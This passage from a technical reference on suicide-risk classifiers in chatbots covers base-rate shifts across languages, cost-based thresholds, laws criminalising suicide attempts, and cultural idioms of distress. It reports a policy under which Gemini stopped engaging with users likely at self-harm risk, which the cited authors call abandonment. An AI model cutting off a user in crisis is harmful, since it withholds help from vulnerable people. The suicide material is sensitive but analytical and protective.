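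Lipton and colleagues warn that their estimator can give negative weights for rare classes, and they replace these with zero before retraining a classifier. If a company did the same when correcting scores for a country, it would set the prior odds to zero, and every message from that country would score zero.

### When expression changes too

Flag counting works if recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in both countries. EM works if risk messages have the same distribution of scores in both countries, and other messages do too. These conditions are weaker than the methods' assumption that each kind of message looks the same in both populations, which is never literally true of two languages. A classifier could meet the weaker conditions if it handled both languages equally well.

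They fail if people in one country often express suicidal thoughts in ways that the classifier scores too low. The table shows two countries where the company uses the classifier from the last example, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% in both. In country A, suicidal messages are rare and the classifier works as well as at home. In country B, suicidal messages are as common as at home (0.20%), but most people use idioms that the classifier misses.

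| Per million messages | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk messages | 500 | 2,000 |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |
| Correct flags | 400 | 400 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 998 |
| Misses | 100 | 1,600 |
| Estimated base rate | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The company sees almost the same number of flags in both countries, so it gets the same estimate for both. The estimate is right for country A but only a quarter of the true value for country B. The flag count gives one equation with two unknowns, the base rate and the recall, so the company can solve for the base rate only by assuming that recall hasn't changed.

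If the company then corrects the scores for the base rate, it makes detection worse in country B, where the base rate is the same as at home and the scores need no such correction. At a threshold of 0.30, the company already misses someone whose idiom scores 0.20, and the correction lowers that score to about 0.06. The correction also makes the company miss someone who wrote more explicitly and scored 0.50. That person would have seen a helpline before, but their corrected score is 0.20.

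Statistical tests are unlikely to detect the mistake. Saerens and colleagues recommend testing whether the base rate has changed before correcting anything, because an unnecessary correction can reduce accuracy. But their test assumes that nothing else has changed, so someone using it could mistake the low scores in country B for a lower base rate.

Lipton and colleagues suggest a way to check the assumption that only the base rate has changed. The company would reweight its labelled messages from home to match the estimated base rate, then compare them with the unlabelled messages from the new country. If the two sets differ by more than chance, something besides the base rate has changed. Between languages, the test would detect ordinary differences in vocabulary and topic. Even if the company could remove those, risk messages make up only 0.2% of the traffic in country B, so a change in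 how people phrase them would barely affect the comparison.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* offers a partial remedy. It divides each class into subclasses and assumes that only their proportions change. For example, explicit statements and hints about being a burden could be two subclasses of risk messages, with hints more common in country B. The method would help if the classifier had learned to recognise both from its training data, but not with an idiom that the classifier can't distinguish from harmless messages.

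Having people review every flag wouldn't reveal the problem either, because in each country they would find about 400 real cases among 1,400 flags, a precision of 29%. But if reviewers who know the local idioms read a random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages from each country, they should find about one real case in country A and 16 in country B.

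## Choosing a threshold from the costs of misses and false alarms

A calibrated score gives the probability that a message expresses real risk, but someone still has to decide how high that probability must be before the system acts. The right threshold depends on how bad a miss or a false alarm would be. A 3% chance may be enough to show a helpline but far too low to justify calling the police.

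### Deriving the threshold

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard rule of choosing the action with the lower expected cost. Costs can be harm or wasted time as well as money. Let p be the probability that a message expresses real risk, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, and suppose correct decisions cost nothing.

- If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA.
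- If the system does nothing, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_miss.

Acting is cheaper when the first quantity is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

p > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_miss)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a company doesn't have to estimate each one separately. Under this rule, it may have to act on a message that is probably harmless. Elkan compares this to a bank refusing a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. Standard training methods are designed to maximize accuracy, which implies a threshold of 50% and treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

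In a crisis classifier, the cost of a miss is the harm that the response would have prevented. Setting it at the value of a life overstates it, because most people who see a helpline banner would have lived without it, and some will die despite it. Elkan warns against measuring different costs from different baselines. In one dataset of loan applicants, the cost of refusing a loan depended on whether the applicant would have repaid it, although the bank's cash is the same either way.

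A more effective response justifies a lower threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth taking if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, it would be worth taking above 5%.

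### A threshold for each response

Because the costs depend on the response, each response tier needs its own threshold. The cost ratios in this table are invented.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm to cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 1 to 200 | 0.5% |
| Human review | 1 to 20 | 4.8% |
| Contacting emergency services | 1 to 1 | 50% |

A message with a 10% chance of expressing real risk would get a banner and a human review but no emergency call. The last row is hypothetical for now. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that referred self-harm cases to the police, and OpenAI had said it did not do so because of its users' privacy.

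Comparing the harm of a miss with that of a false alarm also helps to judge whether a low precision is acceptable. At a base rate of 0.05%, Verily's filter would produce about 16 false alarms for each correct flag. That tradeoff is good if a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, marginal if it is 20 times as bad, and terrible if the two are equally bad.

*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) cites a study of American primary care that assumed a specificity of 95%. Safety planning with follow-up phone calls was cost-effective if at least 0.8% of the flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more expensive, required at least 1.7%. These percentages are for predicting attempts in a health system, so they don't transfer to chatbot messages, but they show that a precision of 1% can be high enough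 for one response and too low for a more expensive one.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel conclude that low precision may not matter if a flag does no harm and the response has other benefits. Fazel helped build a suicide risk calculator, so he has a stake in the debate, but the argument doesn't depend on his tool.

All of this assumes calibrated scores. If a classifier ranks messages well but its probabilities are too extreme, Elkan suggests finding the equivalent threshold from data. For the banner, that threshold is the score at which about one message in 200 is a real case, and finding it requires many labelled messages.

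### How much evidence the text must provide

The rule can also be written in terms of the strength of the evidence in the message, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. The system should act when the likelihood ratio is greater than:

(C_FA ÷ C_miss) × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

With a cost ratio of 1 to 200, showing a banner requires a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 in a country where the base rate is 0.20%, and about 10 in one where it is 0.05%. If a phrase such as "I just want it to be over" were five times as common in risk messages as in others, it would trigger the banner in the first country but not in the second. Adjusting the likelihood-ratio threshold this way gives the same decisions as correcting the scores for each country's base rate and keeping the threshold at 0.5%.

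The required ratios are about 25 and 100 for human review, and about 500 and 2,000 for emergency contact. Few phrases are 2,000 times as common in risk messages as in harmless ones, so a single message will rarely justify an emergency call.

Differences in the relative harm of misses and false alarms can matter as much as differences in base rate. If a miss in the second country were 800 times as bad as a false alarm, the required likelihood ratio there would again be 2.5. A company that adjusts for base rates but assumes the same relative harm everywhere may therefore set the wrong threshold in some countries.

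### Comparing thresholds without an agreed cost

Clinicians, lawyers and users are unlikely to agree that a miss is exactly 200 times as bad as a false alarm. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a method that compares options across a range of cost ratios. It uses net benefit, which counts correct flags and subtracts a discounted number of false alarms:

net benefit = recall × base rate − false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate) × (C_FA ÷ C_miss)

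Vickers and colleagues liken the cost ratio to an exchange rate. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to correctly flagging 7 out of every 100 people and raising no false alarms.

The first example in this reference had 20 risk cases among 1,000 conversations. The original threshold gave 16 correct flags and 49 false alarms, and a lower threshold gave 19 correct flags and 196 false alarms. The table shows the net benefit per 1,000 conversations of using each threshold, flagging everyone, and flagging no one.

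| Cost ratio | Original threshold | Lower threshold | Flag everyone | Flag no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 200 | 15.8 | 18.0 | 15.1 | 0 |
| 1 to 20 | 13.6 | 9.2 | −29 | 0 |
| 1 to 1 | −33 | −177 | −960 | 0 |

The lower threshold catches 3 more real cases and adds 147 false alarms, so it is better than the original if a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad and someone who thinks it is 500 times as bad can both choose the lower threshold without settling their disagreement. But the break-even ratio depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 0.05%, with the same recall and false-alarm rates, it rises from 49 to about 2,000.

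A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability. To find a sensible range of thresholds, Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, so the doctor considers a missed cancer 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A company could similarly ask clinicians and users how many people may see an unneeded banner so that one person at risk sees it.

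When cases are rare, it can be hard for a model to outperform a simple policy. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* reports a decision curve for people prescribed treatment for opioid dependence, in which the model was no better than screening everyone until the threshold probability passed 0.06%. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* argues for judging such models by net benefit instead of precision, but acknowledges that the best policy may be to intervene with no one.

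### Where an attempt is a crime

In Nigeria, people who attempt suicide face up to a year in prison. In the state of Jigawa, which is under sharia, the term can be up to five years, according to The Standard's *Nigeria rethinks criminalisation of suicide*. If a chatbot company's emergency call brought the police to someone who had already attempted suicide, that person could be prosecuted. allAfrica's *Akpabio Insists On Jail Term for Attempted Suicide* (2026) reports that a senator who is also a doctor said in a Senate debate in October that some survivors of suicide attempts had later died by suicide in detention.

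The assumption that correct decisions cause no harm can be badly wrong in some places. If responding to a real case leaves the person worse off than doing nothing, Elkan's analysis implies that the system should never make that response, however high the score.

Counts of the countries that criminalise attempted suicide vary. The International Association for Suicide Prevention's *Policy Position on the Decriminalisation of Attempted Suicide* (2019, updated 2026) cites WHO's 2023 estimate of at least 23. LifeLine International, an association of crisis helplines, lists 25, plus another 27 where the law is unclear.

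The laws also change quickly, and in both directions. IASP's paper gives several examples:

- Pakistan repealed its penalties in 2022, but a religious court reinstated them in May 2026. An appeal is pending.
- Jordan introduced a penalty of up to six months in prison in 2022 for attempts in public places.
- Kenya's High Court ruled the country's law unconstitutional in January 2025, but parliament has not repealed it, so police may still enforce it.

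Nigeria may be the next country to change its law on attempted suicide. Its Senate gave a decriminalisation bill a second reading in October 2026, although the Senate's president wanted to keep the prison term. In November, Nigeria's president asked the Senate to remove the penalty, as Ogundapo (2026) reported in *Tinubu asks Senate to remove criminal penalty from Nigeria's attempted suicide law*. A company that based its emergency policy on a 2025 list of such laws would already be wrong about Pakistan.

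The same laws that may justify a higher threshold for emergency contact may also justify a lower one for a banner. According to IASP, fear of arrest leads people to hide their distress and to avoid emergency services and mental health care. If a chatbot is the only place where someone admits to suicidal thoughts, failing to point them to confidential help is especially harmful.

It is hard to say how far to move the thresholds. Many countries with these laws rarely prosecute, and IASP acknowledges that researchers still need to establish how an unenforced law affects help-seeking. It adds that testimony is scarce partly because people who risk prosecution cannot speak safely.

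### What help is available

A banner is useful only if there is someone to call. LifeLine International's *The Benefits of Investment in Crisis Support Services* (2026) estimates that helplines operate in 138 countries, which leaves more than a third of the world's population without one in their own country. ThroughLine's directory, which Claude's banner uses, covers more countries and lists over 1,500 services. ThroughLine says that only 25% of countries with fewer than a million people have a helpline, and its developer guide lists a lack of funding and legal restrictions on suicide among the reasons.

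Where there is no helpline, the banner prevents less harm, so the rule implies a higher threshold. Offering something else would be better than raising the threshold. Claude's banner can also link to a free digital safety plan, a short personal guide to getting through a crisis. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* lists nine languages for the plan, including Chinese and Russian but not Arabic, Hindi or Swahili, and says more are on the way.

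Emergency responses vary even more. In Singapore, police shifted from enforcement to crisis support after the country decriminalised suicide attempts in 2020, according to IASP. In 2023, Malaysia created crisis intervention officers, who can take people into care instead of custody. Elsewhere, Saltz and Leibowicz heard that emergency intervention can be dangerous for members of minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence.

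An emergency call may also lead to detention in a hospital. WHO's *Mental Health Atlas 2024* (2025) reports that 49% of admissions to psychiatric hospitals were involuntary. The share was 23% in Europe and more than half in the Americas and the Western Pacific. Only 45 countries supplied data, and the figures cover all psychiatric patients, so they are a rough guide to what would happen to a suicidal chatbot user.

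In many countries a hospital bed is unlikely to be available. The median country in Africa has 3 psychiatric beds per 100,000 people, compared with 67 in Europe. An emergency call can do less good where there is nowhere to take the person, even if the police behave well.

The accuracy of human review depends on who is available to read the message. A reviewer who relies on machine translation may see a physical complaint where a native speaker would see despair, and would then miss some of the cases the classifier had found. Before setting a review threshold for a language, a company should check how well its reviewers handle that language, including at night, when the queue may go to an office on another continent.

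Setting thresholds by cost can also leave countries with unequal recall, which some people will consider unfair even if every cost is right.

### Is a false alarm really cheap?

The case for a low banner threshold is that an unneeded banner does almost no harm. Anthropic says it would rather offer unneeded support than miss someone who could use it. Users can dismiss the banner, and nothing happens to their accounts whether or not they use the resources. After the banner appears, it stays hidden for about two hours.

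That pause limits the annoyance, but it can also keep the banner from appearing when a user needs it. If a user sees the banner at 9 p.m. while writing a murder mystery and starts to feel suicidal at 10, the banner won't appear again in time, although Claude's reply may still suggest a helpline.

A more serious objection is that false alarms discourage people from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people who have been suicidal avoid helplines, and that many people hide suicidal thoughts, because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will. A user who sees a banner may not know that it can't put them in a hospital, or may conclude that somebody is reading the conversation.

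Even a small effect of this kind could matter. Suppose that 2% of wrongly flagged users later have a real crisis, and that a quarter of those users say nothing to the chatbot because of the earlier banner. On average, every 200 false alarms would then cause one future miss. That would account for the full weight that the 1 to 200 ratio gives to false alarms, before counting any annoyance. Both figures are invented, and the accounts from Saltz and Leibowicz's consultations don't give a rate. A company could estimate the effect by withholding some borderline banners at random and comparing what users disclose later, although withholding help from people who may be suicidal raises ethical problems.

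The harm from flagging a conversation also depends on what happens to it next. Saltz and Leibowicz found that, under Google's published policy in early 2026, Gemini showed crisis resources and stopped engaging when a prompt had a high probability of involving self-harm. They argue that cutting off a user in crisis can amount to abandonment and do harm in itself. Cutting off someone who isn't in crisis blocks a legitimate request. A threshold of 0.5% may suit a banner beside the conversation, but it would be much too low for a response that ends the conversation.

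### Asking the user

When a message is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask what the person means. Crisis helplines use the QPR (question, persuade, refer) method, in which trained members of the public ask someone directly whether they are thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan. Saltz and Leibowicz raise the possibility that chatbots could play a similar role. In its tests of longer conversations, Anthropic already checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing.

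The answer to a direct question works as a second test. Suppose a message has a 10% chance of expressing real risk, and 70% of people at risk would answer yes, compared with 5% of everyone else. If the answer adds independent evidence, a yes raises the probability to 61% and a no lowers it to 3.4%. Under the thresholds in the earlier table, a yes would justify every response, while a no would mean that human review is no longer justified but the banner still is.

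Asking can also do harm, since a novelist may resent the question as much as the banner. Vickers and colleagues describe how to include the harm of a test. The company decides the most people it would question to find one real case if the answers were always right, and subtracts one divided by that number from the net benefit. If the limit is 500 people, the harm is 0.002 per person. At a base rate of 0.05%, questioning everyone would then do more harm than good, because even if every answer were right, the company would find only 0.0005 cases per person. Questioning only people whose messages have at least a 1% chance of expressing risk could easily be worthwhile.

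Earlier conversations can sometimes show whether a user is at risk, so the system doesn't have to ask. OpenAI uses its safety summaries for this, and in its internal tests users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without them. The summaries can help only if the user has previously said something that indicated risk and the system recognised it.

Asking users directly gives them a chance to explain, but it depends on an honest answer. Where stigma is strong or attempting suicide is a crime, more people at risk will probably say no. If only 40% of them would say yes, a no lowers the probability that a user is at risk from 10% to 6.6%, which is still above the threshold for human review. A company that assumed the 70% figure in these places would cancel the review for people who lied because they feared stigma or prosecution.

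## How the expression of suicidal distress varies

A clarifying question helps only if something in the conversation has already raised concern, and the signs to look for depend on how people in a community talk about suffering. Anthropologist Mark Nichter's *Idioms of distress* (1981), a case study from South India, gave researchers a term for these ways of expressing suffering. It described how high-caste women in a rural area used particular phrases and behaviour to signal distress that they otherwise hid.

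An idiom of distress is a way of expressing suffering that a community shares and understands. It can signal anything from a bad week to a severe illness, and it often points to the cause, such as debt or a family quarrel. Americans, for example, understand "I feel blue" as sadness, but Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Concepts of Distress* notes that the phrase doesn't mean the same thing elsewhere.

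The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, used to speak of "culture-bound syndromes" in its earlier editions. It now distinguishes three cultural concepts of distress:

- A cultural syndrome is a set of symptoms that tend to occur together and that local people recognise as a pattern.
- A cultural idiom of distress is a shared way of talking about suffering, which need not involve any particular symptoms.
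- A cultural explanation is what people believe caused the suffering, such as another person's envy.

One expression can belong to more than one of these categories, so a classifier that recognises the words may still get the meaning wrong. Someone who writes that envy gave them a headache is naming a cause, and the message may be little evidence of how unhappy they are.

### How closely idioms track suicidal thoughts

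More than 130 studies from around the world mention some version of "thinking too much". In Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, the word is *kufungisisa*, which the DSM-5 lists as both an idiom of distress and an explanation for it. *"Thinking a Lot" Among the Khwe of South Africa* (den Hertog, de Jong and colleagues, 2015) is based on interviews about the local version with 20 people in a township near Kimberley. The Khwe, a San community, came there after wars in Angola and Namibia, and nearly everyone in the township was poor and out of work.

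The interviewees named suicidal thoughts as one possible result of "thinking a lot", and one of them knew a man who had died by suicide after brooding over a relative's death. But they also named headaches, bad temper, "madness" and heart attacks. Some episodes lasted an hour and did no harm. A 22-year-old man said thinking a lot could be good, for example when he sat quietly and worked out what he wanted to achieve in life.

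The expression also gives others a chance to help. When a Khwe person sighs and says they are thinking a lot, people nearby usually ask what is wrong. Interviewees considered talking about the problem one of the best remedies, and several thought keeping silent could be fatal.

The Khwe interviewees used the Khwe, Afrikaans and English versions of the phrase interchangeably. A Khwe speaker using a chatbot in English may therefore write "I'm thinking too much", which looks like mild worry to someone who doesn't know the idiom.

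The Bambara word *dusukasi* means "crying heart". *Dusukasi—The Heart That Cries* (Lasater, Beebe and colleagues, 2018) examined how pregnant women and new mothers in rural Mali describe distress, using lists of problems from 31 people and 30 longer interviews. Participants said that difficulties (*gèlèya*) lead to pain (*tôôrô*), pain leads to worry (*hamin*), and long-lasting pain and worry can end in a crying heart.

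They also distinguished between feeling *dusukasi*, which is a normal reaction to something sad, and having it, which is serious and involves exhaustion, constant brooding and withdrawal from other people. Participants said that having it could lead to death or suicide if the woman's problems continued. The verb therefore helps to tell a passing sadness from a dangerous condition, and a translation that renders both as "she is heartbroken" loses this difference.

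An 18-year-old participant gave an example of what such women tell their children: "When you grow up they will tell you where I am." Lasater and colleagues present this as an illustration of death or suicide. Read literally, though, it could mean that the mother is leaving home because she fears that staying will kill her. She is in serious trouble either way, but her words are ordinary enough to appear in a message about a business trip.

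*Ataque de nervios* ("attack of nerves") is a Spanish expression common in Latin American and Caribbean communities. The DSM-5 describes it as an episode of intense upset, with screaming, crying, trembling and heat that rises from the chest to the head. Suicidal gestures are prominent in some attacks and absent in others. If a woman writes that she had an *ataque* at her father's funeral, the phrase alone doesn't show whether it involved suicidal gestures.

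An English word can also take on a local meaning. Weaver, in *Tension Among Women in North India*, describes "tension" as a mixture of sudden anger, irritation, brooding and sleeplessness, often linked to conflict at home. In *A pilot study adapting and validating the Harvard Trauma Questionnaire (HTQ)*, Indian women living in slums who had reported gender-based violence rated "tension" highest in a list of idioms, ahead of "heat in the head" and "sadness in the heart". In *Understanding psychological distress among mothers in rural Nepal*, the word covers mainly physical symptoms linked to social difficulties. A user who writes "too much tension at home" may therefore mean far more than an American would. But tea workers in Bangladesh use the word for worries about food and wages, and *Counting pennies, carrying stress* (2026) deliberately avoids treating it as a clinical sign.

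None of these studies measured how much more often people with suicidal thoughts use an idiom than other people do. Their participants, mostly in small interview studies, reported what they believed the condition could lead to, and some of the Malian material was translated from Bambara into French and then into English. Khwe and Bambara are mainly spoken languages, so what people say to an interviewer may differ from what they would type. *Cultural Considerations in Suicide Risk Assessment with Immigrant and Refugee Populations* (Sadri-Gerrior, Shivakumar and Rouleau, 2026) recommends collecting patients' own words and testing how well they predict self-harm and suicide, which would supply the missing figure.

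Most idioms signal distress in general, not suicide risk specifically. Suppose that in some community "thinking too much" appears in 30% of messages expressing risk and 3% of other messages. If 0.05% of all messages express risk, a million messages would include 150 risk messages with the idiom and about 30,000 others. A company that treated the phrase as a suicide marker would therefore raise about 200 false alarms for each correct flag, even though the idiom is ten times as common in risk messages. That might be acceptable for showing a helpline banner, but not for anything more intrusive.

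According to the interviews, thinking a lot became dangerous for the Khwe when it went on for a long time, when the person couldn't talk about it and when the problem had no solution. This suggests that "I've been thinking too much since March and there is nobody I can tell" is more worrying than "I've been thinking too much" on its own.

A fixed list of phrases would also be hard to compile and would go out of date. *Policy and practice implications of contextual understanding* found no agreed local concepts for milder mental disorders in Sierra Leone, only many overlapping terms and signs. *Speaking of Hunger*, a study from urban South Africa, draws on Nichter's later work to describe how idioms gain and lose importance as circumstances change. Younger Khwe already say "stress", a word with no equivalent in their own language.

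### Shame, bodily complaints and silence

Some suicidal people talk about something else, and some don't talk about their distress at all. Two studies of American veterans show how this can happen. The suicide rate among Asian American and Pacific Islander veterans rose from 10.8 to 31.6 per 100,000 between 2001 and 2021, a much steeper rise than in other groups of veterans. For *You wished the ground would open and swallow you up*, Polzer, Rohs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on the problem, including psychologists, social workers and suicide prevention coordinators. Ten of the 14 were Asian American or Pacific Islander.

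The experts talked most about shame. In many of these families, they said, one person's failure or illness reflects on everyone, so a veteran who admits to suicidal thoughts may feel he has disgraced his parents as well as himself. A message about having let the family down can therefore be a sign of risk even if it never mentions death.

Family can also protect people from suicide. One psychologist described clients who said that pressure from their family made them want to die and that they could never hurt their family by doing it. Clinicians often count family ties as a reason for living, and a classifier trained on that pattern might mistakenly lower the score of a message in which one of these clients mentions devotion to their parents.

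The experts also said that a veteran might complain of headaches, stomach trouble or constant tiredness because these are easier to admit to than a failing marriage. One psychologist had patients who first saw a cardiologist or an eye doctor, but they turned out to have panic, not suicidal thoughts. Such complaints are a good reason for a clinician to ask further questions, but they are weak evidence for a classifier. The study gives no figure for how often tiredness indicates suicide risk, and very few of the many people who ask chatbots about headaches are suicidal.

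In *We don't talk about these things*, Krishnamurti, Mignogna and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Asian American veterans who had had suicidal thoughts, five of whom had attempted suicide. Few had asked for help while they were suicidal. Some didn't want to burden anyone, and others had no one they could talk to about it. One man had never told anyone before the research interview. Most of the veterans who had told a medical professional did so because someone asked them at a routine screening.

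The study probably understates how reluctant veterans are to disclose being suicidal, because participants had to tell a stranger that they had been. The researchers turned away 19 volunteers who reported no such history, and there is no way to know whether some of them were hiding it.

Lowering the threshold might catch a message in an unfamiliar idiom, but it can't detect distress that a user never expresses, as when a suicidal person only asks for help with a spreadsheet. The classifier's measured recall doesn't account for these users either, because the test set contains only messages in which people expressed risk.

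Some people express distress through prayer. After two deaths in her family, a 49-year-old Khwe woman told nobody her thoughts and prayed instead. A prayer can contain a wish to die without any mention of suicide. In one well-known Islamic prayer, the speaker asks God to let them live while life is better for them and die when death is better. In the New Testament, Paul writes that he desires to depart and be with Christ. A believer might repeat either passage in ordinary devotion, or because they want to die now. Clinicians use the term passive ideation for a wish to be dead without an intention to act on it. Where a religion forbids suicide, someone may find it easier to ask God for death than to admit to suicidal thoughts.

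Professionals disagree about how directly to raise suicide. *From Formative Research to Cultural Adaptation* (Böttche, Kampisiou and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 11 Arabic-speaking mental health professionals about a psychological treatment adapted for Arabic-speaking refugees in Germany. Six advised a gradual approach, in which the therapist first asks whether the patient has thought about being better off dead or not waking up in the morning, and only then asks about suicidal thoughts and plans.

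Opinions differed partly because suicide is a crime in some Arab countries, while therapists in German health care must establish clearly whether a patient is suicidal. The researchers adopted the gradual version, which satisfies both concerns by leading up to the direct question. Six out of 11 is a narrow majority of a small group, and the study didn't test whether patients disclose more this way. But a chatbot could easily ask its clarifying question in two steps, and a company could measure whether more users answer.

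### A model of suicide and culture

The psychologist Joyce Chu and her colleagues have tried to organise these influences into a single model. Sadri-Gerrior and colleagues describe its four factors:

- Cultural sanctions are a community's views on whether suicide is ever acceptable, and how much shame attaches to it.
- Idioms of distress include how people express suicidal thoughts, which warning signs are visible, and whether people disclose at all. Some clinicians use the term "hidden ideators" for patients who have suicidal thoughts but don't report them.
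- Minority stress comes from discrimination, social disadvantage and the strain of adapting to another culture.
- Social discord means conflict with, or isolation from, family, friends and community.

The second factor changes the words a classifier has to recognise. Minority stress and social discord affect what people write about. In American research, for example, family conflict is the kind of discord most closely linked to suicide risk among people of Asian and Latino background, while among people of African descent it is the loss of informal ties and of contact with extended family. Cultural sanctions affect whether people write anything, since someone who expects condemnation may keep quiet.

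Chu and colleagues sorted 240 research findings about culture and suicide, and 228 of them (95%) fitted one of the four factors. That percentage measures how much of the existing research the factors cover, not how many people at risk the model can identify.

The findings also come from North American research, much of it about minorities. Minority stress may be important for a Korean student in Los Angeles and almost irrelevant for one in Seoul, even if both write to a chatbot in Korean. But shame and family conflict also affect people outside minority groups, and a questionnaire that Chu and colleagues developed from the model gave useful additional information about suicide risk for them as well.

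### Everyday exaggeration about dying

Indirect expression leads to missed cases, but detection can also raise false alarms because people often talk about dying when they are in no danger. English speakers say they are "dying to see" a film or that someone will "kill" them for missing a deadline. In Spanish, *me muero de hambre* ("I'm dying of hunger") usually means that the speaker is very hungry. Japanese speakers may describe themselves as *shinu hodo* ("enough to die") tired. Korean speakers can add *jukgetda*, roughly "I'll die", to a description of almost any state. *Baegopa jukgetda* means "I'm starving", and *joa jukgetda* means "I'm so happy I could die".

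Grammar sometimes separates exaggeration from a real wish. The Korean exaggeration *jukgetda* has a different ending from *jukgo sipda*, "I want to die". But people also exaggerate with phrases that literally express a wish to die. A Spanish speaker might write *me quiero morir*, "I want to die", after sending a message to the wrong person, and an English-speaking teenager might write the same after tripping in front of the class. The title of Polzer and colleagues' study of suicide prevention uses an ordinary English expression for embarrassment, wishing the ground would swallow you up.

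Words about death are weaker evidence of risk in languages whose speakers use them more freely. Suppose a word for dying appears in 40% of risk messages in two languages, but in 0.2% of other messages in the first language and 2% in the second. The word is 200 times as common in risk messages as in other messages in the first language, but only 20 times as common in the second. At a base rate of 0.05% and the cost ratios used earlier, a word or phrase has to be about 100 times as common in risk messages to justify human review, and about 10 times to justify a banner. The word for dying would therefore justify both responses in the first language but only the banner in the second. A company could count how often each phrase appears in its own traffic and have native speakers read a sample.

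Some people talk of death to describe a danger they believe is real, rather than to exaggerate or express a wish to die. A 79-year-old Khwe woman said that someone who thinks too much every day will have a heart attack and die, and she appears to have meant this as a medical fact. In Mali, a pregnant woman said that *dusukasi* was at risk of killing all the women in her community. She was describing a real danger, including suicide, but someone from elsewhere might take her words for hyperbole. A classifier that learns to ignore phrases such as "this is killing me", because they are nearly always harmless in English, could miss a message like hers.

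### What questionnaires show about the differences

Interviews can show that people describe distress differently, but not how large the differences are, so researchers have compared answers to the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire available in more than 70 languages and dialects. Respondents rate how often nine symptoms have troubled them in the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total score of 0 to 27. The ninth item covers thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself.

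A depression questionnaire should have measurement invariance, meaning that equally depressed people are equally likely to choose each answer, whatever language they speak. To test this, researchers can first look for items that work the same way in two language groups and use them to estimate how depressed each person is. They then check whether equally depressed people from the two groups answer the remaining items differently.

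Three studies apply tests of this kind to different groups. *Are comparisons of mental disorders between Chinese and German students possible?* (Zhou, Xu and Rief, 2020) compares students at one Chinese and one German university. *Cross-cultural validation of the German and Turkish versions of the PHQ-9* (Reich, Rief and colleagues, 2018) separates the effect of language from that of background by comparing Turkish immigrants who answered in German with those who answered in Turkish and with other Germans. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* (Galenkamp, Stronks and colleagues, 2017) analyses answers from 23,182 adults in Amsterdam.

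| Study | Groups compared | Items that worked differently |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 413 Chinese and 416 German students | Interest, sleep, tiredness, slow or restless movement |
| Reich and colleagues, language | 191 Turkish immigrants answering in German, 116 in Turkish | Interest, sleep, tiredness, appetite |
| Reich and colleagues, background | 1,670 Germans and 191 Turkish immigrants, all answering in German | Appetite, concentration |
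| Galenkamp and colleagues | Six ethnic groups | None |

The differences on single items had little effect on the totals. Reich and colleagues estimated that the group answering in Turkish was 1.03 standard deviations more depressed than the group answering in German when they used only the items that worked alike, and 1.04 when they used all nine. (More than half of the first group were hospital inpatients, which explains most of the gap.)

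The item about suicidal thoughts doesn't appear in the table's last column. However, *Measurement invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) and Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, which covered Britain, Ireland, Spain and Italy, found that Spanish respondents scored slightly lower on it than equally depressed British ones. These results count against the idea that suicidal thoughts mean something entirely different in each culture.

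However, they don't show that people express those thoughts in the same way. Everyone who takes the PHQ-9 gives a numerical rating to the same explicit statement, whereas a crisis classifier has to work with whatever people write unprompted. A Turkish and a German user might give the same answer to the ninth item but use very different words in a conversation.

The tests also can't detect when everyone in one country understates all nine symptoms to the same degree. Their answers would still be consistent with one another, and people there would appear less depressed. A company that interprets a low number of flags as a low base rate makes the same mistake.

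Few people report suicidal thoughts, so small studies could easily miss a difference on that item. Even in Amsterdam, so few people chose the higher answers that Galenkamp and colleagues reduced the item to a yes or no, so their test can't show whether the groups distinguish in the same way between having such thoughts on several days and nearly every day.

### The body, the mind and the stereotype

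A common claim is that people in Asia express distress through bodily complaints and people in the West through emotions. Sadri-Gerrior and colleagues make a version of this claim about Chinese patients and Canadians of European descent, and the experts in the veterans study largely agreed. If the claim were reliable, a company could give bodily complaints more weight in Chinese than in German.

The students in Zhou and colleagues' study don't fit this pattern. On the PHQ-9, German students were more likely than equally depressed Chinese students to report tiredness and trouble sleeping, while Chinese students were more likely to report a loss of interest. On a separate questionnaire about bodily symptoms, the German students reported more headaches and back pain, and the Chinese students reported more pounding hearts and shortness of breath. The second questionnaire failed the test of measurement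 invariance, so its total scores can't be used to tell which group had more symptoms overall.

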